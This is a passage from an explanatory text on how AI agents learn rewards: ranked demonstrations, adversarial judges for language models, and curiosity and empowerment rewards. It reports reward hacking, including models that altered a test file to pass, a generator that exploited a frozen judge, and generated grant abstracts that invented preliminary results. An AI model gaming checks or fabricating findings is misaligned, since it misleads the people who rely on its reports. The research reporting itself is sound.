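A learner can also surpass a demonstrator by working out what made some demonstrations better than others. This is the idea behind T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). It works as follows:

1. Collect several flawed demonstrations and rank them from worst to best.
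2. Train a neural network to assign rewards so that better demonstrations have higher totals, using the same formula as for comparisons between clips.
3. Train an agent to maximise the learned reward.

Suppose someone is recorded clearing a table three times, leaving six, four and two cups behind, and the owner ranks the recordings in that order from worst to best. A reward that falls with each cup left behind explains the ranking. The best policy under that reward leaves no cups, although none of the recordings show this.

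With 12 ranked demonstrations per game, T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, often more than twice as high. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs, which left a lot of room for improvement. The main experiments used the games' true scores to rank the demonstrations.

D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum introduced later in 2019, does not need anyone to rank the demonstrations. It trains a policy by behavioural cloning, then makes the policy take more and more random actions. It assumes that more randomness makes performance worse, so it automatically ranks the less random results higher. In their experiments, D-REX beat its demonstrator on most tasks. Its assumption is reasonable for driving a kart but less useful for a task where random actions do little harm.

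Both methods can extrapolate the wrong thing. If the better recordings of the table were also the faster ones, the learned reward might favour speed, and an agent that maximised it might break the cups. The agent may also exploit the reward's errors in situations the recordings don't cover, as with any learned reward.

Comparisons can also let an agent outperform the demonstrator. Agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on both demonstrations and comparisons beat the human expert in two of nine games, Pong and Enduro, though the expert was not very good at Enduro.

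How human input limits performance depends on how a method uses it. Copying limits an agent to roughly what the expert can do. Comparisons can teach it things that the judge can recognise but not do. A ranking can improve it further if the learned reward extrapolates correctly.

### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but people gave it the rules, a method of scoring finished games and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. The rules define winning exactly, so they specify the whole objective. AlphaProof relied on a formal language and a proof checker that people had built. It also relied on about a million problems in ordinary language, which another model translated into formal statements. At the Olympiad, people translated the problems.

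R1-Zero's questions came with answers or tests, and its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and code. Developers seldom pay for such text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), which studied 64 models, argues that paying the people who wrote the text should be the largest expense in producing a model.

These results are strong evidence that an agent can learn to reach a goal without being shown how if a program can check whether it got there, but they don't show that people can avoid specifying the goal. Silver and Sutton describe the earlier successes in games and simulators as closed problems with precisely defined rewards, and acknowledge that those agents did not go on to solve open-ended ones. A household robot, for example, has no rules like those of Go to determine whether it has tidied a kitchen the way its owner likes.

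AI systems proved major open theorems in 2026, some of them with certificates from the proof checker Lean. A certificate is public evidence that a proof is correct, but readers can't tell from it whether the model learned from human proofs, expert judgements, automatic checks or some mixture of these. DeepMind and DeepSeek described the rewards behind AlphaProof and R1-Zero. For systems whose developers have not described their training, a finished proof isn't enough to determine what the model learned from.

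### Which costs recur

Zhang and colleagues' project shows how a recurring human cost can become mostly a fixed computing cost. Their system, DataFarm, starts with a written request and one recording of the robot in its surroundings. An AI agent then builds a simulation of the task, along with a program that performs it and a test of success. A video model makes the simulated runs look real. Setting up a task costs about $21, plus $5 for instructions to the video model, and each recording then costs about 80 cents. The average cost of N recordings is therefore

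($21 + $5) / N + $0.80

DataFarm's recordings cost $1.06 each for 100 and 83 cents each for 1,000. The labour for a teleoperated recording of the same length costs about $2.86 in North America, however many the operator makes. Robots trained only on DataFarm's recordings succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for robots trained on teleoperated ones. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the figures were 87 and 46. The gap probably widened because DataFarm's recordings included varied surfaces and lighting, while the teleoperated ones all came from one scene.

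Generated demonstrations aren't always as good as human ones. In *DREAM* (2026), they were less useful than the same number of teleoperated demonstrations, and did better only when there were more of them. But generating many demonstrations can take very little human time. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) generated 2,000 from about a minute of human work, after a 30-minute robot setup, whereas teleoperating 150 took about two hours.

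| Human input | Mostly paid once | Paid again |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Robot and controls | An operator's time for every recording, and new recordings for new tasks |
| Expert answers | Marking criteria, for each question | Hours of work for every new question |
| Comparisons | Instructions for annotators | New judgements for each task, and as the agent's behaviour changes |
| Answer keys and software tests | The program that runs the check | An answer or a set of tests for each new problem |
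| Game rules | The rules and scoring method | Almost nothing while the game stays the same |
| Proof checkers | The checker and its formal language | New statements to prove, which a model can help to write |
| Pretraining text | Writing that many later tasks can draw on | New text as the world changes |

Even at the highest level Yang and colleagues describe, people provide independent oversight, and that work recurs too. A game's designers can finish its rules, but the owner of a household robot will buy new cups, invite guests and change their mind about where things go, so somebody will have to keep checking that the robot's reward suits the household.

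## Learning rewards from expert answers in language models

An expert's written answer can cost a developer hundreds of dollars, so it matters how much a language model can learn from each one. The usual method is to train the model to reproduce the answers. Some newer methods train a second model, the judge, to distinguish the experts' answers from the first model's, and use the judge's output to reward the first model.

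### Fine-tuning as cloning

Supervised fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on questions paired with expert answers. If x is a question and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the expert's answer, training adjusts the model to maximise

log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Training a language model to imitate expert answers is behavioural cloning. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy π learns to pick the token that the expert picked. When the model writes an answer, its earlier tokens become part of the state, so one odd sentence can lead to states that never occur in the expert answers.

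In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on popular human-written stories from Reddit. Its stories lost coherence and got stuck in repetitive loops, and a judge model preferred them to human stories less often than before the fine-tuning. Copying expert answers can also favour wording over substance. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers from GPT-5-Chat. A fine-tuned model shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat's answers than a model trained with a judge did, but GPT-4o scored it lower.

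Experts' answers also tend to leave out the reasoning. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and many chains could lead to the same answer. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that maximising the probability of the expert's answer would mean summing over all these chains, which is impractical. Developers can instead fine-tune the model to answer without reasoning, or pay for worked solutions.

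### Using a judge's verdict as the reward

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, introduced a method called Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), which trains a reasoning model on questions and final answers, with no worked solutions and no verifier. It adapts the contest between policy and discriminator in GAIL. One language model, the generator, answers questions, and a separate one acts as the judge. Each round of training works as follows:

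1. The generator writes several attempts at each question, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A program checks the format. Malformed attempts get a reward of 0, and the judge never receives them.
3. The judge reads the question and one final answer, without the reasoning, and outputs a single token: A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The probability it gives to A is the reward.
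4. An algorithm called GRPO subtracts the average reward for that question from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It makes attempts with positive results more likely, including their reasoning, while a penalty keeps the generator close to its original behaviour.
5. The judge trains on the reference answers and the new generated answers, labelled by source. It usually skips this step if its recent accuracy is above a threshold, since a judge that improves too fast may give every attempt nearly the same low reward.

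Suppose four attempts at a multiplication receive rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first attempt about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. If all four answers were wrong, a verifier would give each of them 0 and the generator would learn nothing from the question, but a judge could still score one wrong answer above another.

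Unlike in fine-tuning, the generator trains only on its own text. The reference answers affect it only through the judge.

### What an ideal judge measures

Let p(y) be the probability that an expert gives answer y to a question, and π(y) the probability that the generator does. The best possible judge outputs

D = p(y) / (p(y) + π(y))

If experts give an answer 80 percent of the time and the generator gives it 20 percent, D is 0.8. When the generator also gives it 80 percent of the time, D falls to 0.5. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for judges that compare two answers in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. The ideal score is the logarithm of p(y)/π(y), plus a constant that depends only on the question.

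In both formulas, the reward measures how much more typical an answer is of the experts than of the generator, not how good the answer is. If a question has one right answer and the experts always give it, the reward still separates right from wrong, because a wrong answer has a p(y) of 0 and so a reward of 0. If there are several good answers, the ideal judge gives a low reward to a good one that experts seldom choose. If the experts make a particular mistake, the judge rewards the generator for making it too, until the generator makes it as often as they do.

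### Matching a verifier without using one

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks whose answers a program can check, using the program only to measure the results. The generators and judges were Qwen3 models. In one task, Countdown-Code, the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and write the expression in a Python file.

| Task and generator | RAL, larger judge | RAL, smaller judge | Verifier as reward | Fine-tuning |
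|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers (0.6B) | 0.949 (4B judge) | 0.861 (0.6B judge) | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Countdown-Code (1.7B) | 0.878 (32B judge) | 0.718 (1.7B judge) | 0.858 | 0.449 |
| Chemical formula from a text code for a molecule (8B) | 0.816 (32B judge) | 0.773 (8B judge) | 0.679 | 0.945 |

On the first two tasks, RAL's lead over the verifier is within the margin of error, and RAL trained for longer. Still, a judge matching an exact check is impressive. On chemical formulas, RAL clearly beat the verifier, perhaps because the generator started with low accuracy and many groups of attempts contained no correct answer for the verifier to reward.

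The fine-tuning score of 0.005 is hard to compare with RAL's because Bou and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models with reasoning turned off. The small model had to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any working, while RAL's generator had up to 2,048 tokens for each attempt. The result shows that a model learns little about multiplication by only copying bare answers, but we can't conclude from it that RAL would beat fine-tuning on worked solutions. Fine-tuning was simpler and worked better on chemical formulas, which apparently need less written reasoning.

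RAL's judges also received more help than the phrase "reference samples alone" suggests. In Countdown-Code, the judge's instructions explained that a valid solution uses each number once and reaches the target. The judge received only the expression and a note of whether the generator had altered the test file. GPT-5.5 wrote the reference solutions and a program removed the invalid ones, so a verifier helped prepare the data even though it played no part in the reward. The formula task is a cleaner test of learning from reference samples alone, because the judge's instructions contained only the question.

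### What the related methods require

| Method | Expert data | Check on the model's answers | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAL | Final answers | Format only | Scores one answer at a time |
| RARO | Final answers | None for correctness | Compares an expert's answer with the model's, and may declare a tie |
| R-AIRL | Full reasoning and answers | Whether the final answer matches the expert's | Scores the reasoning, at the end or along the way |
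| VARL | Final answers | A verifier | Scores chosen features of the answer |

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and judge, and the judge reasons in writing before it decides. The judge can declare a tie, because having to guess between two equally good answers would make the reward noisy. On a version of Countdown, RARO reached 54.4 percent accuracy, compared with 57.7 percent for training with a verifier and 40.7 percent for fine-tuning. On harder mathematics problems, a 7B model reached 57.5 percent with RARO, 66.2 percent with a verifier and 42.3 percent with fine-tuning. RARO also works for poetry, which no program can check. GPT-5 preferred RARO's poems to the experts' 25 percent of the time, compared with 5.9 percent for fine-tuning, though equally good poems would be preferred half the time.

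Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worried that a judge would learn to recognise the experts' style. Their method, R-AIRL, treats the model's own reasoning as a good example if it reaches the expert's answer. The bad examples include expert reasoning with deliberately inserted errors. R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, taking the best of three reward versions for each combination. Comparing the final answer with the expert's serves much the same purpose as an external verifier when the expert is right, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of external verifiers.

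VARL, by Damani and colleagues, keeps the verifier and multiplies the verifier's result by the judge's probability. A wrong answer therefore gets a reward of 0 no matter how human it looks, and a right answer gets a higher reward the more human it looks. On a set of faulty Python programs, VARL raised the share of correct repairs from 50 to 65 percent while keeping the edits about as small as human programmers' edits. A model trained with the verifier alone tended to rewrite the whole program.

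VARL's judge can also compensate for a flawed verifier. In another version of Countdown-Code, the model could pass by changing the test, and one in ten demonstrations included this cheat. Models trained with the verifier alone cheated more than 96 percent of the time. With VARL, cheating rose briefly, then fell to about 1 percent, probably because the judge learned to recognise cheating once it became common. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) similarly adds a judge to the reward of a system that generates chords.

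### Why the judge has to keep learning

Bou and colleagues next asked a generator for "a scientifically plausible research paper abstract" without naming a subject. The 5,000 reference abstracts were all medical or biomedical, which the generator had to learn from the reward given by RAL's 14B judge. For comparison, they trained another generator against Claude Haiku 4.5 with fixed weights. Haiku was given one generated and one real abstract and had to pick the real one. Its instructions stated that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical.

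The generator trained against Haiku earned more and more reward, but by the end, 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic outside the intended field. With RAL, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell at first, then recovered.

The formula for the ideal judge shows why further training of the judge prevents this kind of collapse. Suppose one real abstract in 1,000 is about oysters and microplastics, while 98 percent of the generated ones are. D for that theme is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.98), or about 0.001. A frozen judge keeps rewarding a successful trick however often the generator repeats it. If the judge keeps learning, repetition makes the trick a clearer sign that an abstract was generated, and the reward for using it falls as the judge updates.

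The comparison with Haiku changed several things at once, because Haiku was a different model, compared pairs, gave all-or-nothing rewards and had no training on the references. Ye and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with their method, GAD, in which the judge learns to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from a smaller model's. When they trained the judge in advance and froze it, the smaller model was exploiting it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, much longer than GPT-5-Chat's. The frozen reward models in Atari failed in much the same way. When the judge kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

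A judge that keeps learning can forget what it learned earlier. Suppose a model stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. A judge that trains only on the latest answers will learn about refusals and gradually lose the ability to detect invented facts, so the model can go back to inventing them. Ma and colleagues drew half of the judge's comparisons from earlier stages of training, which improved the trained models' results by 1 to 2 percentage points. When Cai and colleagues removed old answers from RARO's training, a 1.5B model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3 to 35.4 percent, and the model cycled through a fixed set of tricks.

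*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies another weakness of judges trained on pairs, like GAD's. They are trained to distinguish the expert's answer from the model's, but not the model's better answers from its worse ones. For a given average score, the judge does best in training when it gives all the model's answers the same score. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of answers, so when these become tiny, random noise can determine which answers it reinforces.

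### What fooling the experts shows

RAL's most ambitious test used grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A generator with 32 billion parameters wrote each abstract from the proposal's title alone. The references were about 20,000 abstracts of funded proposals, and the judge had 235 billion parameters. Evaluators then read a real and a generated abstract with the same title and tried to identify the generated one.

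People who held or were studying for a biomedical PhD picked the wrong abstract 55 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 9 points, so they did no better than chance. Abstracts from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash fooled them between 21 and 37 percent of the time, but these models had not been trained with RAL on NIH abstracts. The generator had already fooled people 44 percent of the time before RAL. It improved more clearly against a panel of five language models, which it fooled at most 4 percent of the time before RAL and 35 percent after. Fine-tuning on the same abstracts also reached only 4 percent, so RAL taught the generator something that fine-tuning had not.

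But the evaluators judged only which abstract was real, not whether the proposed experiments would work or deserved funding. Since all the references came from funded proposals, the judge also never learned how funded proposals differ from rejected ones.

One of the generated abstracts that fooled most of its human evaluators and all five models proposes a treatment for acute kidney injury. It describes preliminary studies in which a new nanomedicine worked better in mice than bardoxolone methyl, a drug in clinical development. The generator was given only a title, so it made these studies up. Bou and colleagues note that as training went on, the abstracts began to base their hypotheses on "purported preliminary findings", which they present as a sign of more coherent scientific argument. Training on the reward would also be expected to produce such claims, because real applicants often describe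 preliminary results, and an abstract that invents some looks more like a real one.

A larger judge could detect invented results that were implausible or inconsistent, but not all of them, because a real result and an invented one can be worded identically, and a judge that receives only the title and abstract must give both the same score. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the generator and the judge. The judge could then learn that real abstracts agree with their results, and the reward would fall when a generated abstract did not.

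### The experts' goals or the look of their answers

Some evidence suggests that judges learn more than how answers look. In RAL's multiplication task, wrong answers tended to get higher rewards the closer they were to the right number, especially from larger judges. When Fanconi and colleagues used R-AIRL's learned reward to choose the best of 16 attempts, it beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. Rewards learned on one subject also helped to choose answers in others, which a reward based only on one dataset's style probably would not do. However, R-AIRL's judge had learned partly from whether answers matched the expert's, so its results are weak evidence of what a judge learns from the source of an answer alone.

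Damani and colleagues tested a judge alone by removing the verifier from VARL. The model learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but its repairs became no more accurate. Whether an edit is correct depends on what the program does when it runs, which is harder to detect from a demonstration than the edit's size. In their story-writing experiment, a judge that received the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories fluctuated during training. Training became steadier when the judge instead received summaries of features that people had chosen, such as plot, style and tone.

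A judge can infer an expert's goal from an answer only to the extent that pursuing the goal leaves traces the judge can detect. Exact arithmetic leaves clear traces, but honesty about an experiment may leave none in an abstract.

Even a successful judge doesn't give people a clear statement of the goal. As in GAIL, an ideal judge ends up giving every answer a 0.5 probability of having come from the expert, so the lasting product is the trained generator. Cai and colleagues found that their judge could prefer very different answers at different stages of training, and that its written explanations did not form a stable set of standards. This makes it hard to inspect the inferred goal before a model trains on it.

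### The price of a large judge

In Countdown-Code, smaller judges stopped helping or made the generator worse, and only the 32B judge, about 19 times the generator's size, overtook the verifier. For the grant abstracts, the 235B judge had to score about 1,000 abstracts per update, or about 2 million over 2,000 updates. When the judge also trained during an update, it learned from about 3,000 examples. It outputs only one token per abstract, and developers can discard it after training, but a program that checks multiplication needs almost no compute. RARO saves memory by using one model as both generator and judge, but the judge has to write out its reasoning, and on Countdown RARO needed more training steps than training with a verifier did.

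The reference answers may cost more than the computing. NIH abstracts are free to download, but many fields have no such archive. The smallest reference set in the RAL experiments had 5,000 answers. An answer that takes an expert three hours would cost $72 to $1,200, so 5,000 of them would cost $360,000 to $6 million.

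## Curiosity, control and other intrinsic rewards

The classic intrinsic rewards encourage an agent to seek novelty or control, and they need no expert answers. Their formulas don't include a task, so they make an agent useful only if exploring or controlling its surroundings teaches it skills that people want.

### Rewards for surprise

One simple approach trains a neural network to predict what will happen after each action, and rewards the agent when the prediction is wrong. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used the formula

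r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a list of features of the next state, φ̂(s′) is the network's prediction of that list, and the double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences. η sets the scale.

Suppose η is 1 and the only feature is the number of cups in view. A robot opens a cupboard expecting no cups, finds four, and gets a reward of 8. The next time, it predicts three and gets 0.5. Once it predicts all four, opening this cupboard gives no reward, and the robot does better by opening another one.

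The choice of features matters a great deal, because a robot that tried to predict every pixel of its camera image would keep failing to predict the leaves moving in the breeze outside the window. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict which action the agent had just taken from the states before and after it. This network tends to learn features that describe things the agent's actions affect. Leaves don't help it predict the action, so its training doesn't encourage it to represent them.

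In a maze built from the video game Doom, the agent got a reward from the game only when it reached a goal about 350 steps away. Agents without a curiosity reward never reached the goal, while agents that also received one achieved a perfect score in 66 percent of runs. On an easier version, the curious agent still reached the goal when random noise covered 40 percent of its view, but the noise badly hurt the performance of an agent that predicted pixels.

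Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It crossed more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying limited how much of the game it could see. It couldn't get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump.

When this agent moved to the third level and continued training, the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 98. It could already predict everything before a difficult spot that it couldn't pass, so its reward fell almost to zero and its policy slowly degenerated.

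### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested how well agents learn from curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. They used the games' scores only to measure the results. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can get a high score even if its only reward is 1 point for every step it stays alive.

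Curious agents scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games when they used the features that Pathak and colleagues had developed, and in 70 percent when they used features from an untrained network with random weights. With more computing power, the Mario agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game.

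These agents learned to score because scoring led to new situations. In Breakout, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times. A curious agent therefore avoids losing, even without a penalty for dying. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity leads to good play partly because game designers keep showing new things to players who make progress.

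The results were surprising at the time, but random play is a weak baseline, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play. The explanation about game design also gives a reason to expect less from curiosity elsewhere. Kitchens, for example, aren't designed so that tidying them leads to new experiences. A tidy kitchen is more predictable than an untidy one because the cups are in the same place every evening, so a robot rewarded for surprise would earn more by dropping the cups than by putting them away.

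### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for wrong predictions has a well-known flaw, which researchers illustrate with a television showing random static. The agent can never learn to predict the static, so it can keep collecting reward by watching it.

Suppose a robot has a remote control, and each press makes a screen black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The robot's reward is the squared error of its prediction. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so every press gives a reward of 0.25 no matter how long the robot trains.

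The robot gets a reward of 1 the first time it opens a cupboard. If each visit halves the error, later visits give 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. From the fourth visit, a press of the television gives more than opening the cupboard. The cupboard's total reward never exceeds 2, which the television passes after 8 presses. A hundred such cupboards give at most 200, which the television passes after 800 presses.

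The same thing happens if the reward is −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened. With a perfect model, the average reward is the entropy of the outcome, so an agent will seek out the most random events it can find. A two-colour screen gives an average reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, per press, and a television that jumps to one of 1,000 channels at random gives about 6.91.

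Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment by putting a television in a maze of nine rooms and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel. The agent received the curiosity reward and a reward for reaching the far room. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning, although some agents eventually reached that room consistently.

The features that had ignored random noise in Doom did not solve the problem here. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that those features are vulnerable when the agent has the remote control. A channel change is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so representing the screen helps a network predict the agent's actions.

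### A prediction problem with a fixed answer

The same year, another team with several of the same members tried giving the agent something to predict that was never random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, started with a neural network f whose random weights never change. It takes an observation and outputs a list of numbers, which have no particular meaning. A second network, f̂, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same output, and the reward is its error:

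r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error indicates how unfamiliar an observation is. Suppose f outputs 0.7 for a view of an open fridge. If f̂ outputs 0.1 on the robot's first visit, the reward is the squared error, 0.36. After many visits, f̂ might output 0.65, which would reduce the reward to 0.0025. A very powerful f̂ could in principle learn to copy f on every possible input, so that even new observations would earn no reward. Ordinary training did not cause this problem in a test on images of handwritten digits.

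The method, called RND, is best known for its results on Montezuma's Revenge, one of the two games where agents trained from human comparisons alone had made no progress. The player has to find keys and avoid traps across 24 rooms, and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues added RND's reward to the game's own score.

| Training reward | Average score in Montezuma's Revenge |
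|---|---|
| Game score only | 2,497 |
| Game score plus error in predicting the next observation | 400 |
| Game score plus RND | 8,152 |
| Average human player, for comparison | 4,753 |

As far as the researchers knew, no earlier method had beaten the average human score on this game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Agents trained only on RND's reward, without the game's score, consistently found more than half.

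Most RND runs used 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of play at 60 frames a second. RND did not solve exploration in general. In Private Eye it scored 8,666, compared with 69,571 for the average human, and in Pitfall! it found no positive rewards. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them earlier. The agent did this only rarely, by chance.

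The score of 400 in the table results from an unintended version of the noisy-television problem. To stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, the researchers had made the game randomly repeat the previous action. An agent near the edge of a room therefore could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next room. The agent rewarded for prediction error ended up going back and forth between two rooms, where its error always stayed high. It behaved similarly in Pitfall! and Private Eye.

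RND avoids this problem because f always gives the same output for the same observation. It still has trouble with a television that keeps showing new pictures, since f̂ has never trained on them.

### Rewarding improvement

The best-known answer to the noisy television problem is to reward an agent for improvement in its predictions, now usually called learning progress. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built agents in 1990 that received reward for prediction errors, then switched to rewarding learning progress in 1991.

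*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes the idea in terms of data storage. An agent keeps a record of everything it has observed and looks for patterns that let it store the record in less space. Its reward is the number of bits saved. If it learns a rule that shrinks the record from 1,000 bits to 700, the reward is 300. An agent that sits in the dark soon has nothing left to compress, and an agent that watches static can't compress what it sees, so neither gets a reward. Discovering Newton's law of gravity would earn an agent a large reward, because one short formula simplifies the description of many falling objects.

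In the kitchen, learning progress is the error before an update minus the error after it. The cupboard gives a reward of 0.5 when the error falls from 1 to 0.5, then rewards of 0.25 and 0.125 as the error keeps halving. Once the robot has learned to predict 0.5 for the television, its error stays at 0.25, so each press earns no reward.

In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) argues that curiosity helps people and machines solve problems whose rewards are rare or misleading. Curiosity can also produce a curriculum without a teacher. If an agent is rewarded for improving at a task, it gets no reward from tasks that are far too hard or that it has already mastered, because it isn't improving at them. As the agent improves, tasks that used to be too hard start to give reward.

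Learning progress was hard to measure for a long time, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no known way to do it with a feasible amount of computing. One alternative that needs less computing is to train several predictors and reward the agent when they disagree, since on pure noise they should all learn to predict the same average. Another is to have a network predict how noisy each outcome will be and subtract that from the reward. Both methods take time to learn which outcomes are noise.

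Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measure progress with two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other, called the error model, predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

r = (predicted log of the old error) − (log of the current error)

If an update halves the error, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because of the logarithms, this holds whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.01 to 0.005. For the television, the old and new errors are the same, so the reward is 0.

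Hou and colleagues use the expected old error. Keeping a copy of the old network and comparing the two on each observation would be simpler, but they show that a single comparison can be negative even when the model has learned something. They also prove that the reward is at least proportional to the information the model has gained, and that under some further conditions it is zero only when the gain is zero. The proof assumes normally distributed noise that is independent from step to step. Because the bound is one-sided, a high reward does not guarantee that the model has learned a lot.

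One of their tests used Mountain Car, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, one extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of possible position and speed combinations that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
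| Disagreement among predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error, with features learned by guessing actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt learning progress much less than the other methods. But its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was smaller than the variation between runs, and without noise it did clearly worse than disagreement. In a 3D maze, it explored the most when there was a noisy wall or a noisy action, but a rival method explored slightly more without them. It began scoring in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed 50 million. Learning progress is therefore a good choice where there is a lot of noise, but not the best one everywhere.

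Learning progress also depends on what the learner can learn. Schmidhuber points out that the digits of π look random to a program that searches for statistical patterns, although a short program can compute them. An agent that can't find the short program makes no progress and will treat the digits like static. A robot could ignore something important for the same reason.

The opposite mistake seems more serious for a household robot. A reward for learning progress steers the robot away from things it can't learn, but can still encourage it to learn things nobody wants it to. How a plate breaks when dropped from different heights is partly predictable, so the robot could make real progress by dropping a lot of plates. Schmidhuber assumes that explaining the past better can only help with future tasks, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could be harmful and "kill the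 cat".

### Rewarding control

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. It treats the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions A as the input and its later observations O as the output. Empowerment is the channel's capacity:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; O) = max over p(a) of [H(O) − H(O|A)]

H(O) is the entropy of the observations, which measures how varied they are. H(O|A) is the entropy that remains once we know the action, so it measures how much of the variety the agent doesn't control. The difference, I(A; O), is the mutual information between actions and observations. The maximum is over every way the agent could choose its actions.

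Suppose a remote control has eight buttons. If each button reliably selects a different channel, H(O) can be as high as 3 bits, H(O|A) is 0, and empowerment is 3 bits. If every button selects one of eight channels at random, H(O) and H(O|A) are both 3 bits and empowerment is 0. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has no incentive to watch the noisy television, though it might be drawn to one whose channels it can control.

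Empowerment is lower when an agent's actions have unreliable effects. If two buttons each do the opposite of what they should one time in ten, empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits.

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) describes empowerment as a combination of variety and control, or keeping one's options open. An agent can increase its empowerment by moving to a state where more options are available, such as a room with several unlocked doors. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does, so a robot standing idle in the middle of the kitchen with a full battery could have high empowerment.

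Kiefer compares empowerment with a newer proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for taking varied actions and reaching varied states. If only the actions count, a robot that picks at random among four actions at each step earns ln 4, about 1.39, per step, or about 13.9 in total with a discount factor γ of 0.9. If it falls down the stairs and can't move, it earns nothing more, so it has a reason to avoid the stairs even without a reward for survival. But if unpredictable changes of state also count, as the full formula allows, a screen of static becomes attractive again.

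### Learning skills that look different

An agent can also use mutual information to learn a set of skills. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known method, DIAYN, in *Diversity Is All You Need*. It works as follows:

1. Pick a skill number z at random and give it to the policy.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to guess z from each state.
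4. Reward the policy when the discriminator guesses well, using r = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

Here q(z|s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill. With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the robot goes to a corner of the kitchen that it visits only when using skill 3, the discriminator might give skill 3 a probability of 0.9, for a reward of about 1.28. If all four skills lead to the same place, the reward is 0. DIAYN resembles GAIL, except that its policy earns reward for making the discriminator's job easier. Another term keeps the actions within each skill as random as possible.

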